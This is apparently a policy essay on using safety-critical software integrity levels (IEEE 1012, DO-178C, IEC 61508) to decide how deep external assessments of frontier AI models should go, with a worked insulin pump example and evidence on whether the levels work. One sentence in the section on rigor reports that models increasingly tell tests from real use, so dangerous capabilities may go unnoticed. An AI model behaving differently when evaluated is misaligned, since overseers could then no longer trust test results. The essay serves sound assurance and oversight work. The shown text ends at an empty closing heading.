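# Matching the depth of external frontier AI assessment to risk tiers: what software integrity levels offer

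## The question: which AI models should get which external checks

In an external assessment of frontier AI, people outside the developer examine an advanced AI model, its safeguards or the developer itself. Laws and company policies already sort AI models and their developers into tiers and attach duties to each tier. Engineers have long sorted safety-critical software, such as that used in aircraft, reactors and medical devices, into similar tiers called integrity levels. Unlike most AI tiers, an integrity level determines which checks the software must undergo, how thorough those checks must be and who may carry them out.

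### Checking software in proportion to what depends on it

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its specification (the written account of what it must do), from validation, which checks that it serves its intended use. Suppose the specification for a car's brake software requires full brake pressure within a fifth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal. Engineers verify the software by measuring the delay and comparing it with that figure. They validate it by having an ordinary driver brake on a wet road and seeing whether the car stops as the driver needs it to. Software can pass verification and fail validation because the specification itself may be wrong. For example, it may leave out what should happen on ice.

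Some programmes hand this work to people outside the development team. In independent verification and validation, the checkers choose their own methods, answer to different managers and have a budget that the developer does not control. The case for the extra expense rests largely on what can happen without this independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recounts the history of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had by then delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. One case is not enough to measure how much independence improves safety, but it illustrates how commercial pressure can reach checkers who work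 for the firm they are checking.

Independent checking is slow and expensive, and a car's radio software doesn't need it. The driver only loses the music if that software fails, whereas people may die if the brake software fails. An integrity level is a grade that records this difference, so the brake software gets a high grade and the radio software a low one. Under a standard such as IEEE 1012, which has four levels, each grade carries a set of minimum tasks, which are the checks required at that level.

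### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A single such model can write prose, produce computer code and work through scientific problems. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category as better models appear, even if it hasn't changed.

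Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

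Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of X-ray images, to improve it at one kind of task. The result is a derivative, a model made from another model, and it may behave differently from the original.

An agent system is a model joined to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. A model alone can describe how to book a train ticket, but an agent system can search the timetable, compare fares and buy the ticket. Being able to take such actions also gives it more ways to do damage.

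### External assessment in late 2026

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he pointed out that independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries to make sure they will not catch fire. He said nobody was forcing AI companies to submit to anything similar, and that they more or less wrote their own rules.

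This field and software engineering use some of the same terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for training compute, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it. Assessment covers both. A developer's claim therefore plays the role that the specification plays for brake software. The analogy is imperfect, since outside assessors have done little verification in this sense, partly because companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to confirm.

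The same authors surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigor, standardization, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Practice has since moved much further on some dimensions than on others.

Access has changed the most. In the survey, most assessors had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and study its outputs, as any customer can, though a few had more. The deepest arrangements the authors knew of included some internal documents, the model's written intermediate reasoning, versions of a model that do not refuse requests, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company on particular points. Assessors rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internal workings.

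In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought in six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes them as having "employee-like access". A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company said it expects such access to let embedded evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak to employees directly. This is one company's arrangement, only weeks old, and much of what Anthropic describes is still planned.

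The scope of external assessment has also widened. At the end of 2025, assessors concentrated on what models could do, above all in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters, cyberattack and deception. They paid little attention to the company around the model, and the survey identified no outside assessment that explicitly examined a frontier developer's safety culture. Some work in 2026 looked beyond individual models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. Using non-public material, METR concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which no test of a single model could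 have established.

Rigor is harder to improve by agreement. Assessors in the 2025 survey rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. They also had a fraction of the developers' computing power and staff. Funding has since eased part of this shortage, with METR reporting in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but the scientific problems remain. The worst behaviour an assessor finds in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still described it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably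 measure what assessors want to measure. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations leave out how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities, or how much its answers vary with the prompt.

Brundage and colleagues found one-off assessments rather than continuous monitoring. Developers often changed their systems, sometimes during an evaluation, without giving outsiders early access to reassess them, so nobody could tell how long a finding stayed valid. Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle notice such changes as they happen. But METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic still covers a single month, and assessors have no rule for deciding when a finding is no longer valid.

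Reporting has improved but is still limited. In 2025 the documents that companies published alongside new models often mentioned outside evaluators only in the abstract and left out their methods. The six METR evaluators, by contrast, can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and in the November assessment it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This tells readers far more than a passing mention in a company's own document, but they still can't see most of the basis for METR's conclusions and have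 to trust METR where the text is missing.

No common standard yet governs external assessments. The 2025 survey found that they almost always ran under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for meaningful independence, several evaluating organisations with different expertise, transparency about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. It cites early adopters of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, but says far more work is necessary. On the same day, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

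Scale and independence remain the weakest points. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes in this field had a few hundred full-time staff in total. Participation was voluntary, and assessors who hoped to see a company's next model had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture now each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. But Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Frontier companies have pledged,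 in an accord with the White House, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts rest only on the companies' goodwill and that this is not enough.

### From a tier to a depth of assessment

Even if every frontier developer accepted outside assessment, someone would still have to decide how much of it each model should get. The main AI tiers are of limited use for that decision. Some laws set a threshold of training compute. Developers' own policies define capability tiers, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and US state and federal rules and proposals add further categories. Most of these tiers determine what the developer must do, such as publish a safety policy, report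 incidents, guard the model's weights or add safeguards before release. Few specify how deep an outside assessment should go, meaning how much it covers, what access the assessors have, how long they get and what errors they could be expected to detect.

Requiring audits can achieve very little by itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as a warning, because the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

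The depth of an external assessment currently depends on what the company will agree to and what assessors choose to take on. There are too few assessors to meet demand, and according to Brundage and colleagues, they prioritize systems by expected risk and by how much they could learn from the work. This makes sense for a young research field, but it is a poor way to allocate safety checks because it can lead to heavy audits of systems that pose little risk and light audits, or none, of systems that pose a great deal. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that grade how deep an audit goes, but the scale still needs a rule for matching levels to models.

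The integrity level provides such a connection for conventional software. It has five parts, each of which can be compared with what exists for AI.

1. Assignment is the test that decides which level a piece of software falls into. For the car, engineers consider how bad a failure would be and how likely. AI rules have used stand-ins such as training compute or a developer's revenue, as well as measured capabilities, which may be unknown when the developer has to be told its tier.
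2. Each level then has its tasks, the checks that become mandatory and the rigour they require. This is the part that most AI tiers lack.
3. Independence determines how far the checker must stand from the developer. The car maker's own staff can test the radio, while the brakes may call for outsiders with their own budget.
4. Reassignment changes the level when the facts change. If the maker lets the brake software steer as well, the old analysis no longer holds. A frontier model can gain abilities after release through new tools or better prompting, with no change to its weights.
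5. Levels also have to pass to reused and combined parts. If the radio shares a processor with the brakes, a fault in the radio can reach the brakes, and its low grade is safe only if engineers keep the two apart. For AI, the corresponding cases are the derivative that somebody fine-tunes from an assessed model and the agent system that somebody builds on top of one.

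## How a software integrity level is assigned and what it makes mandatory

IEEE 1012 is the verification and validation standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It covers how to assign an integrity level and which checks that level makes mandatory, in enough detail for a reader to start with a description of a piece of software and produce a list of tasks.

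The rules explained below come from the edition of the *IEEE Standard for Software Verification and Validation* approved in December 2004 (IEEE, 2005). The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, was published in August 2025. One of its stated purposes is still to identify the minimum tasks for a four-level scheme (IEEE, 2025), although individual tasks may have changed.

### From two categories to four levels

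The first edition divided software into critical and noncritical instead of assigning levels (IEEE, 1986). Software was critical if its failure could affect safety or cause large financial or social losses. Every project needed a written verification and validation plan. For critical software, the plan had to include a fixed list of minimum tasks, which IEEE only recommended for noncritical software. The same tasks were therefore required whether a failure might cause a minor injury or kill hundreds of people, and none of them were required for software that fell just short of critical.

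Other fields already used finer grades. *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems* (Hecht, Hecht et al., 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that most safety standards outside nuclear power classified systems by risk, meaning the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. Such schemes naturally have several levels, so the amount of checking can rise in proportion to the risk. They also let engineers use what they know from experience about how often and how badly systems fail.

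IEEE did the same four years later, when its revised standard introduced four integrity levels and set minimum tasks for each (IEEE, 1998). The 2004 edition made only minor changes, including adding security analysis to the mandatory tasks. IEEE (2012) kept the integrity levels and extended the standard to hardware and whole systems.

### Criticality analysis

Engineers assign the levels through a task called criticality analysis. They break the software into elements, which may be requirements, functions, modules or subsystems. For each element, they ask what would happen if it didn't work correctly and whether anything could prevent or limit the harm. The 2004 edition's main scheme combines the two answers.

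| Level | Consequences if the element fails | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave, such as loss of life, loss of the system, or economic or social loss | Impossible |
| 3 | Serious, such as permanent injury or major damage to the system's performance | Partial to complete |
| 2 | Minor | Complete |
| 1 | Negligible | Unnecessary |

An element needs no level at all if its failure would have no consequences for the system's operation.

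The level depends on the job the software does in a particular system. The same sorting routine could be level 1 in a music player and level 4 in a reactor's shutdown system. The length of the code and the cost of writing it do not affect the level. A training compute threshold, by contrast, measures what went into making a model and does not account for what people will use it for.

The scheme leaves some cases unclear, such as a failure that could kill someone but that a safeguard would probably stop. Loss of life points to level 4, but level 4 assumes that no mitigation is possible, and the examples for level 3 stop at permanent injury. Someone has to judge how much the safeguard should count in setting the level.

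Once each element has a level, the whole software system takes the level of its highest element. Adding trivial functions does not lower that level, however many there are.

If a low-level element can influence a higher-level one, as a car's radio could if it shared a processor with the brakes, the checkers must raise the lower one to the same level. The same applies to tools such as compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler takes the level of the software it translates, since it could introduce an error that nobody would find by reading the source code. Reused software gets its level from its new setting, whatever level it had before.

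### The alternative matrix

IEEE does not insist on this scheme. An annex to the 2004 edition offers another, which replaces the question of mitigation with one of likelihood. It has four grades of consequence:

- Catastrophic covers loss of human life, complete failure of the mission and extensive financial or social loss.
- Critical covers major permanent injury, partial loss of the mission and major damage to the system.
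- Marginal covers severe injury or illness and some financial or social loss.
- Negligible covers minor injury and inconvenience to the operator.

Engineers find the level by reading across from the likelihood and down from the consequence.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probable | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 |
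| Occasional | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
| Infrequent | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows run from most to least likely, so "reasonable" is the highest grade. Each row describes how often the system enters a state that contributes to the error. This measure suits software because software doesn't wear out. A faulty line of code may do no harm for years and then fail whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs, so engineers have to estimate how often that combination will arise. IEEE attaches no numbers to the four grades, though some industries express them as probabilities.

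Six of the matrix's sixteen cells contain two levels. IEEE deliberately allowed this overlap so that each project could account for its application and the measures that reduce the risk. In those cells, a developer who wants less checking has some room to argue for the lower level.

A project may also use its own integrity levels. The general standard on integrity levels that IEEE (2013) adopted from the international standards bodies does not prescribe a particular set. But a project that applies the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 with different levels must map them to that edition's four levels and their minimum tasks, and record the mapping in its plan.

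### Who decides, and when the level changes

The standard recommends that the acquirer (the customer), the supplier, the developer and independent authorities such as a regulator agree on the levels. A developer hoping to save money with a low level would then have to persuade people with other interests. However, IEEE uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the standard uses "should" for this agreement, so a project can conform without it.

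As a firmer safeguard, the checkers must verify that any levels the developer has assigned are correct, and must assign the levels themselves if nobody has. They must also document the basis for each assignment, so that a later reader can see why the checkers judged one element more dangerous than another.

The checkers first assign a level while the customer is still drafting a request for bids, before anyone has written code and possibly before a design exists. They base the level on a preliminary description of the system and a statement of what it is for. The level then determines the minimum tasks and informs the budget and the degree of independence.

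IEEE deals with the uncertainty by requiring the checkers to repeat the criticality analysis at the concept, requirements, design and implementation stages, and again when somebody modifies the finished software. This is mandatory at all four levels, because software wrongly assigned a low level would otherwise not get the analysis that might reveal the mistake.

The level can rise or fall. A design that connects a harmless function to a dangerous one raises the harmless function's level. A mechanical limit that stops a motor, whatever the software commands, can lower the level of the software that drives it. The checkers may suggest such measures, which gives the developer a legitimate way to reduce the burden of checking by making the product safer. The managers of the checking work must consider whether each proposed change affects the assigned levels. If it does, they add tasks or change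 the scope of existing ones.

### The minimum tasks

For each task, the 2004 edition describes the work and lists the inputs the checkers need and the reports they must produce. To evaluate source code, for example, they need the code, the design documents, the coding standards and the user documentation. The task list therefore largely determines what the checkers get to see. Outside assessors of frontier AI, by contrast, have mostly had to negotiate access with each company.

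At level 1, the checkers must still perform the criticality analysis and evaluate the software's requirements and design. They also review the developer's own plans for integration tests, which examine how the parts work together, and for system tests, which examine the complete product. Level 1 sets no requirements for component tests, which examine the parts separately, or for acceptance tests, which help the customer decide whether to take delivery.

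Level 2 adds component and acceptance tests to the review, along with traceability analysis. In this analysis, the checkers match each requirement to the design and code that fulfil it, then work backwards to find any code that fulfils no requirement. They must also evaluate the source code and analyse the interfaces through which parts of the system exchange data.

At level 3, the checkers must plan and design their own tests instead of reviewing the developer's, which gives them a better chance of covering situations the developer never thought of. Their component tests, for instance, must cover timing and accuracy, behaviour at the limits of the permitted inputs, and behaviour under stress and error conditions. Level 3 also requires three further analyses at every stage from concept to maintenance. Hazard analysis covers ways the system could cause harm, security analysis covers ways it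 could expose or lose information and services, and risk analysis covers technical and management problems in the project.

Level 4 adds little to the list. The checkers must also verify the contract and examine how the developer divided the requirements among hardware, software and the user. Levels 3 and 4 differ mostly in how the checkers carry out the tasks that both levels share.

IEEE describes that difference in terms of intensity and rigor. Greater intensity means a wider scope of analysis, across more of the system's normal and abnormal operating conditions. Greater rigor means more formal techniques and records. Both must be in proportion to the integrity level. In IEEE's example, the checkers might document a level 4 hazard analysis formally and consider failures in each module. At level 3, they may consider only significant failures and record them informally as part of a design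 review. The same task could therefore mean a long separate study or a few pages in the minutes of a meeting.

The example is a suggestion, and the rule that effort must be "commensurate" with the level doesn't specify a number of hours, tests or pages, so the people doing the work must decide much of this themselves. Hecht and colleagues had already concluded that verification and validation have no natural end point. Any limited list of tasks for safety-critical software therefore reflects its writers' experience or judgment, the resources they had, or both.

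Because the steps between levels are uneven, the choice of level also matters more in some of the matrix's double cells than in others. If the parties choose level 3 instead of 4 for an error with catastrophic consequences and occasional likelihood, the task list hardly changes, though the rigor may. If they choose level 2 instead of 3 for an error with marginal consequences and probable likelihood, the checkers no longer have to perform hazard, security and risk analyses or design their own tests.

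A project can add optional tasks to the minimum ones to suit its application. IEEE's suggestions include algorithm analysis, simulation, usability analysis, witnessing the developer's tests and an independent risk assessment. Doing less than the minimum is harder. A project may adapt tasks when its development method eliminates or merges a step, and the plan must declare any waivers, name who can approve a deviation, and require a reason and a statement of the effect on quality.

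### A worked example

Take an imaginary insulin pump, which a person with diabetes wears to deliver insulin under the skin. Its software has two elements. The dosing function calculates each dose and drives the motor, and the log display lists past doses on a screen.

The checkers begin with the dosing function. Too much insulin can kill by lowering a person's blood sugar, and it can't be taken back once the pump has delivered it, so the main scheme puts the function at level 4. The matrix classes death as catastrophic. Suppose the worst error would appear only if the user changed a setting during a dose, which users occasionally do. For a catastrophic consequence with an occasional likelihood, the matrix gives level 4 or 3, and the parties have little reason to choose 3 because the design contains nothing to catch an overdose.

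The log display is assigned level 4 because it can influence the dosing function, which is level 4. Considered alone, the display would look like level 1, because a blank screen is merely annoying. But the dosing function reduces each new dose to allow for insulin still active from earlier ones, and it reads the earlier doses from a file that the log software can alter. If a fault in the log software erased the lunchtime dose, the dosing function could deliver too much insulin in the afternoon.

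The developer does not want to pay for level 4 checks on a list of past doses, so it changes the design. The dosing function now keeps its own record and sends a copy to the log software, which cannot send anything back. A log error could still affect dosing through the patient, who might repeat a lunch dose that the log fails to show. The developer therefore moves recent doses to a screen that the dosing function controls, and the log display keeps only monthly totals for a clinician to review. A wrong total is a minor problem that the clinician can correct by downloading the pump's own record. At the next criticality analysis, the checkers confirm that the separation holds and assign the log display level 2.

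The pump's software as a whole is still level 4, the level of its highest-rated element. The plan also records each element's own level, so tests of the complete pump presumably run at level 4, while checks on a single element follow that element's level. The main tasks are then as follows.

| Stage | Dosing function and complete pump (level 4) | Log display (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Verify the contract | None of its own |
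| Concept | Evaluate the concept; analyse criticality and traceability; check the division of requirements among hardware, software and user; analyse hazards, security and risks | Evaluate the concept; analyse criticality and traceability |
| Requirements | Evaluate requirements; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality; plan system and acceptance tests; assess how the developer controls versions and changes; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Evaluate requirements; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality |
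| Design | Evaluate the design; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality; plan component and integration tests; design all tests; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Evaluate the design; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality; review the developer's component test plan and designs |
| Implementation | Evaluate the source code; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality; write test cases; run component tests; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Evaluate the source code; analyse traceability, interfaces and criticality; review the developer's component tests |
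| Testing | Run integration, system and acceptance tests; analyse traceability; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Analyse traceability; otherwise covered by the tests of the complete pump |
| Installation | Audit and check the installed software; update hazard, security and risk analyses; write the final report | Contribute to the final report |
| Operation | Evaluate new constraints and operating procedures; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Evaluate new constraints |
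| Maintenance | Revise the plan; evaluate anomalies; repeat the criticality analysis and any affected tasks; assess migration to new equipment and retirement; update hazard, security and risk analyses | Revise the plan; evaluate anomalies; repeat the criticality analysis and any affected tasks |

The checkers would do the dosing function's hazard analysis one module at a time. They would ask what happens if the timer runs fast, if the motor driver fails to stop when commanded, or if the calculation rounds up when it should round down, and they would formally record the answers. They might add an algorithm analysis for the dose calculation and a usability analysis, because a patient could easily misread a screen.

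Suppose the developer later fits a mechanical limiter that stops the motor after a safe maximum dose. The parties could reasonably reconsider the dosing function's level. Moving it to 3 would remove only a couple of mandatory tasks, but the checkers could limit the hazard analysis to significant failures and might need a less strict form of independence.

### Levels in aviation

Aircraft software has its own integrity levels, from A down to E. *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), known as DO-178C and published by the US standards body RTCA, sets out these levels. American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. A safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines how severe the effect of a failure could be, and that severity determines the software's level.

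| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

DO-178C sets objectives, whereas IEEE 1012 lists tasks. An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, with some freedom in choosing how. For example, testing at levels A to C must exercise every statement in the code, and at levels A and B it must also take every decision both ways.

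Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, but both are demanding. The developer must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is running, the tests must show the effect of the pressure alone and of the pump alone. The developer must also verify any machine instructions added by the compiler that can't be traced to the source code.

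Among the levels that have any objectives, by far the largest drop is from C to D, which removes 36 objectives, including every requirement to measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. IEEE 1012 has a similar pattern, with nearly the same tasks at levels 4 and 3 and the main change between 3 and 2. In both standards, a disagreement about a middle boundary affects the list of checks far more than one about the top boundary.

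DO-178C requires less than the IEEE standard at the lowest level. Software at IEEE's level 1 still has mandatory tasks, including repeated criticality analysis, but DO-178C sets no objectives for level E. Once the certifying authority accepts that level, the developer has nothing further to demonstrate under DO-178C. Safety then depends entirely on the level being assigned correctly, because no later software check under the standard would reveal an effect that the safety assessment had missed.

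## Whether higher integrity levels produce safer software

A correctly assigned integrity level protects people only if the extra checks it requires find flaws that would otherwise have hurt someone. Engineers have relied on integrity levels for decades but have collected little evidence that software built to a high level fails less often than software built to a low one.

### Levels defined as failure rates

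IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in all industries. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each SIL sets a target for how often a safety function, such as cutting off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high, may fail dangerously. An IEEE 1012 level instead reflects what would happen if the software failed.

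*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) sets out two groups of targets, one for functions that are needed no more than once a year, like the boiler cut-off, and one for functions that work continuously or often.

| Level | Chance of failure each time a rarely used function is needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour in continuous or frequent use |
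|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The columns correspond because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A cut-off that is needed once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 100 million hours.

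Suppose the boiler's pressure gets too high every two years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The cut-off can then be allowed to fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. This calculation assumes that whatever raises the pressure doesn't also disable the cut-off.

### A numerical target and a process to follow

Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a simple valve will fail. But software faults all come from mistakes in the specification, design or code, and Redmill explains that the usual methods for predicting random failures do not work for these. IEC 61508 therefore uses the safety integrity level (SIL) to set how rigorously the developer must work. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including documented processes, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. Higher levels add stricter methods.

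The requirement is therefore a failure rate, but the evidence is mostly a record of work done. Redmill repeats a warning by the engineers Hamilton and Rees against the false argument that a system is SIL 3 because it was required to be and its developer followed the SIL 3 process. Following the process gives some grounds for confidence, but usually not enough to show that the software meets the target failure rate. The standards' writers matched methods to levels by judgment, and no calculation connects a particular method with one failure in 10 million hours. Redmill also cites a complaint by Lindsay and John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, that standards offer little guidance on assessing whether a system has reached its level.

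Redmill also objects to what a level leaves out. Suppliers had begun to advertise products such as "a SIL 3 pump", although safety depends on where the pump is used and what happens if it stops. A level also doesn't show which property matters most. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart, leaving controllers without radar. A target for the number of failures would count the outage as one failure, however long it lasted. A safety system can also be dangerous itself, as when a fire system releases a smothering agent into a room full of people.

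### What testing can confirm

For the most critical software, developers cannot avoid the argument about process by testing the finished software, because measuring its failure rate would take far too long.

One target for flight-control software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

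If software fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours under realistic conditions without failing is *e*^(−*λt*). To rule out a rate worse than one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run so long that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. This gives *t* = ln(20)/*λ*, or about 3 billion hours, which is 342,000 years for one copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years, and no copy could fail in that time.

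For software in continuous use, the same formula gives the amount of testing needed to support each SIL at the highest failure rate that level allows.

| Level | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

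Testing could confirm SIL 1 and perhaps SIL 2, but not the two levels reserved for the most dangerous functions.

Other statistical approaches reach much the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini worked out that after a test with no failures, an observer with no prior opinion of the software should give only even odds that it will run for as long again before failing, even if the test lasted a billion hours.

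Fixing faults as they appear takes too long to reach the flight-control target. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, so the ones left are rare. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

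A developer's past success with a process is also limited evidence that its next project will succeed. If a method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one will fall short is still one in twelve.

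Rarely used functions are easier to test because testers can count demands instead of hours. By the same reasoning, about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 4, and a computer might run them quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing has made very extensive simulation feasible, but add that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the means of judging each answer can be trusted. Targets have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while a later reactor design proposed for Britain required no more than one failure in a billion.

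The standards differ on whether to use such statistics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, though it acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. DO-178C gives no guidance on such methods because its writers did not trust the results.

### Comparing flaws across levels

Counting flaws is more practical than waiting for failures. Andy German, who led a group of software and safety engineers at the British defence company QinetiQ, reported one such comparison in CrossTalk (2003), a US journal of defence software engineering. The article draws on static analysis of military aircraft software. Static analysis examines code without running it and can reveal, for example, that a program uses a variable before giving it a value. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of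 code and included flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes.

German used static analysis to compare software developed to Levels A and B of DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. Only Level A required the expensive tests of each condition within a decision, but flaw rates at the two levels did not differ significantly.

Flaw rates differed much more between programming languages. Average rates for C ranged from 26 to 167 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for high-integrity software. Language may not explain the whole gap, since teams that chose SPARK may already have been more careful.

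German's result counts against the assumption that the most expensive level must produce code with the fewest flaws, but it is weak evidence about levels in general. The article does not give the flaw rates at A and B or the number of systems at each level, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have missed. Only about 1% of all the flaws had safety implications, so Level A could have prevented more of those without noticeably changing the total. A and B also have almost the same objectives, so comparing C with D would be more informative.

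Defect counts from different projects are also hard to combine. Ladkin (2005) reports that four specialists, including McDermid, agreed that good practice produced software with less than one defect per thousand lines, far below German's figures. The two sources may well have counted different things, since static analysis can flag code that never causes a wrong result. Even at one defect per thousand lines, a 300,000-line system would contain 300 defects.

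In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway explain why better comparisons are scarce. They organised a 2014 workshop on whether software safety standards work and found little compelling evidence either way. Companies hold most of the data and may fear that releasing it would help competitors or lead to lawsuits. Defect counts are also hard to compare, because one company may log every defect while another logs only those that remain after its first tests. Serious accidents are too rare to support firm conclusions.

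McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on accidents. It checks whether each higher level removes more uncertainty about the software than the level below. Experts would first identify the doubts that each of a standard's requirements addresses and those it leaves open. If that looked promising, researchers could run experiments, perhaps with students, and then study company data. McDermid speculated that some standards would fail, including EN 50128 for railway software, but reported no results.

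### The case for keeping levels

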